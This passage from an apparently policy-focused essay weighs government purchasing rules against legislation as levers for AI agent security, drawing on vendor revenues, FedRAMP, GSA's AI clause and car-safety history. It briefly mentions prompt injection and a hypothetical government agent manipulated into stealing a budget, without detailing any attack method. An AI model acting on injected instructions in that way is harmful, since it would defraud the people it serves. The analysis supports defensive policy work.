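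OpenAI's government contracts are also small relative to its revenue. Even if the Pentagon had spent all of the $200 million 2025 contract in one year, it would have provided at most 2% of OpenAI's annualized revenue, which Quartz's *OpenAI just got a $200 million U.S. defense contract* put at more than $10 billion. OpenAI's 2026 deal with the Pentagon will probably bring in only millions of dollars over 15 months, according to a report relayed in PYMNTS's *OpenAI Teams With AWS to Strengthen Government Partnerships*. The company had projected $30 billion in revenue for the year.

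In September 2026 OpenAI went beyond the earlier one-dollar offer. Its *Expanding AI access and cyber defense* (2026) announced that federal, state, local and tribal governments would pay no license fee and only half the usual usage charges until the end of 2028. More than a million government employees already had access to ChatGPT. At the normal price of $15 a month each, a million licenses would bring in $180 million a year, or 0.6% of the projected revenue.

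However, government customers may be worth more to a vendor than they pay. PYMNTS notes that corporate clients often see high-profile government work as a sign that a vendor is trustworthy. Losing the government's approval can have the opposite effect. Anthropic told the court that the Pentagon's blacklisting had disrupted negotiations worth about $180 million with financial institutions, and that one financial technology customer had halved a $10 million contract. In its prospectus, the company warns of "significant reputational harm" regardless of how the litigation ends (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*).

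Anthropic had reason to stress its losses in court, and Amodei publicly told customers that the label didn't affect the vast majority of them. Even if the losses were as large as the company said, they came from a public accusation that it was a security risk. A vendor that doesn't meet a contract requirement would probably lose much less private business, so *L* for an ordinary purchasing rule is closer to the value of the government sales.

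The cost of security certification is small for companies as large as OpenAI. Thirteen cloud providers spent $12.4 million on their initial FedRAMP approvals, from $300,000 to $3.7 million each, according to Security Boulevard's *GAO Report Details FedRAMP ATO Challenges and Costs* (2024). GAO cautioned that data on actual costs were limited and that providers had calculated them differently. The figures also predate FedRAMP's newer 20x route. Still, the average was about $1 million, which OpenAI can easily justify if certification reassures even a few corporate clients. A start-up that had to spend $3.7 million might never earn that much from agencies.

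There appear to be no comparable public figures for complying with GSA's AI clause or for making an agent more resistant to prompt injection. Judging by the available numbers, agencies seem able to get large vendors to accept audits, reports and special settings, but probably not a change that would annoy millions of private customers.

### The case for purchasing

Governments can set conditions on what they buy without a new law. Issues in Science and Technology's *To Ensure More Trustworthy AI, Use an Old Government Tool* calls procurement a potentially "critical regulatory lever" that researchers and policymakers have overlooked. The procurement law scholar Jessica Tillipman points out in *‘Voluntary’ Until the Government Is Your Customer* (2026) that the US government is the largest buyer and also writes the rules and controls access to federal business.

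Tillipman's example is a June 2026 executive order under which AI developers may give the government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. The order expressly creates no licensing requirement, but an agency could refuse to buy from developers that did not take part, or give a higher score to those that did. Tillipman expects such preferences to turn into minimum requirements over time.

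Speed is the easiest advantage of purchasing to confirm. OpenAI negotiated its Pentagon agreement in a few days and announced new limits on domestic surveillance three days later, after a public backlash, according to Tillipman's *Military AI Policy by Contract* (2026). GSA took about seven months to get its clause from first draft to first use, which is still far faster than the EU's Cyber Resilience Act. The drawback is that the parties to a contract can remove a term as quickly as they added it.

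A contract can also name a specific test for prompt injection and a passing score, whereas lawmakers usually have to write in general terms. Many buyers are not this specific. Mulligan and Bamberger (2019), in *Procurement as Policy*, argue that agencies treat the purchase of machine-learning systems as ordinary contracting and so leave policy choices to vendors. The Regulatory Review's *Procuring the Algorithmic State With Better Policy Analysis* describes one of their examples, a system used in criminal sentencing. The evidence suggested that the vendor had decided how the system should account for gender, which was an important policy question.

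The same could happen with an agent's permissions. If the finance ministry never considers whether its agent should be allowed to write to strangers without approval, the vendor decides by choosing the default setting.

GSA's first draft had the opposite fault. Tillipman (2026), in *The GSA's Draft AI Clause Is Governance by Sledgehammer*, agreed that the draft addressed real gaps, such as insufficient rights to test products, but objected that it put buyer protections, sourcing rules and political conditions into a single overburdened clause.

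Critics also doubt that agencies know enough to write good terms. The procurement law scholar Albert Sanchez-Graells argues that public buyers are badly placed to act as gatekeepers for digital technology, according to a review in Jotwell. Buyers have to turn broad principles such as fairness and safety into workable contract terms. An abstract circulated by the Law and Technology Workshop calls public procurement a "blunt regulatory instrument" because agencies have limited bargaining power, know less than vendors and rely too much on generic templates. It proposes legislation, joint purchasing and standard AI contracts.

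Central testing could solve part of this problem. In March 2026, NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation agreed to support evaluations on the GSA platform where agencies test and adopt AI. If the center published a test for prompt injection, every agency could cite it in contracts.

The June executive order uses a less open standard. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models the order covers based on a classified benchmark, so vendors don't know what threshold to build to. Tillipman accepts that the test questions have to stay secret, because developers would otherwise train their models to answer them, but she wants the government to publish the method.

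Another company often stands between the government and the vendor, although purchasing is also supposed to give the government direct access. The design software company Figma built AI features for its federal customers on Claude. In May 2026 it warned investors that the government's dispute with Anthropic might hurt its federal sales, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Spat With US Emerges as Risk Factor for Figma, Others* (2026). In such cases the government can put pressure on the model's developer only through the company that sells the finished product. Tillipman notes that main contractors have a strong incentive to pass requirements on, because they could face fraud suits if a supplier's failure makes their own certifications false. They have little influence, though, if they account for only a tiny share of the developer's sales.

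Some AI tools reach government without a normal purchase. Tech Policy Press' *Want Accountable AI in Government?* asks how local governments can review AI proposals that bypass the usual solicitation process. For example, if a vendor adds an agent to software a city already owns, the purchasing office may have no chance to set terms.

### The case for regulation

Tillipman's best-known criticism of "regulation by contract" is that a contract binds only the parties who sign it, and that they can write it without public debate. She was writing mainly about whether contracts can restrain the military's use of AI for surveillance and autonomous weapons. She is more optimistic that agencies can use purchasing to make vendors secure their products. In her June essay, she called contracting "highly effective at conscripting the market", though weak at restraining the government.

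Her point about late remedies matters for security too. Under ordinary federal contracts, a vendor that disagrees with the government usually has to keep working and seek money afterwards. Similarly, the finance ministry could terminate the contract for its agent after a theft, but that would not recover the budget.

The main advantage of a law is that it can require a safeguard for ordinary customers even when a vendor would find it cheaper to sell a separate government edition. This advantage depends on the law's wording. The Cyber Resilience Act, for example, leaves out most agents that people use only through a website. The advantage also depends on enforcement, and a regulator with thousands of products to watch may notice a missing safeguard later than an agency that uses the product every day.

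A law can also affect vendors that sell nothing to government. For them, *L* is zero, so no purchasing rule can satisfy the first condition, however carefully agencies check. OpenClaw's developers sold nothing to government. A law might not have changed their decisions either, but it could have affected the companies that sell products based on OpenClaw.

Supporters of regulation also expect laws to last longer than contract terms. The White House budget office ended mandatory software attestations with a memo, while repealing a statute takes a legislative vote. But legislators can weaken a law without repealing it, as the EU did when it postponed the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems.

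Public debate is a less clear advantage. Mulligan and Bamberger argue that ordinary procurement doesn't meet the standards of administrative law, which requires agencies to reason openly and avoid arbitrary decisions. That criticism applies less to GSA's clause than to a private deal between an agency and a vendor, because GSA twice asked for public comments and changed the text in response.

### From contract terms to law

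Governments can also start with purchasing rules and follow them with regulation. Tillipman gives the example of FedRAMP, which began as guidance from the White House budget office on how agencies should authorize cloud services. It soon became a practical requirement for selling those services to the government, and Congress later wrote it into law with the FedRAMP Authorization Act. The law made the program more durable but did not extend it to vendors without government customers.

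Car safety rules went further, from government purchases to all new cars. In 1964 Congress told GSA to set safety standards for the cars the government bought. GSA's list, published the next year, included seat-belt anchorages, padded dashboards and steering columns that gave way in a crash. In 1966 Congress passed a safety law for all new cars and required the first standards under it to build on existing ones. Many of those first standards, issued in early 1967, drew on GSA's list. Carmakers then had to provide the features to every buyer.

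Congress can also use a law about federal purchasing to change what vendors sell to other customers. Section 508 of the Rehabilitation Act requires agencies to buy technology that people with disabilities can use. Vendors had to document how accessible their products were, and other large buyers began asking for the same documents. According to Tillipman, vendors found it cheaper to make one accessible product than to maintain separate federal and commercial lines. This is an example of the second condition, although she gives no cost figures. Accessibility features rarely inconvenience other users, so *N* was probably small.

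The sequence can also stop or reverse. Tillipman wrote on 23 June 2026 that federal risk frameworks outlast the administrations that create them, citing CMMC, the Pentagon's certification scheme, as one example. Three weeks later the Pentagon suspended CMMC's wider outside audits but kept the underlying standard, so her prediction held only for the requirements.

A purchasing rule for AI agents could serve as a trial for a law. If agencies required a published injection test for two years, legislators would learn what the test cost, how many vendors passed and how often attackers still succeeded. Vendors that had already paid to comply might then support a law that imposed the same cost on their rivals. Their support would make the law easier to pass, but they would also have a reason to push for a test that suits their own products.
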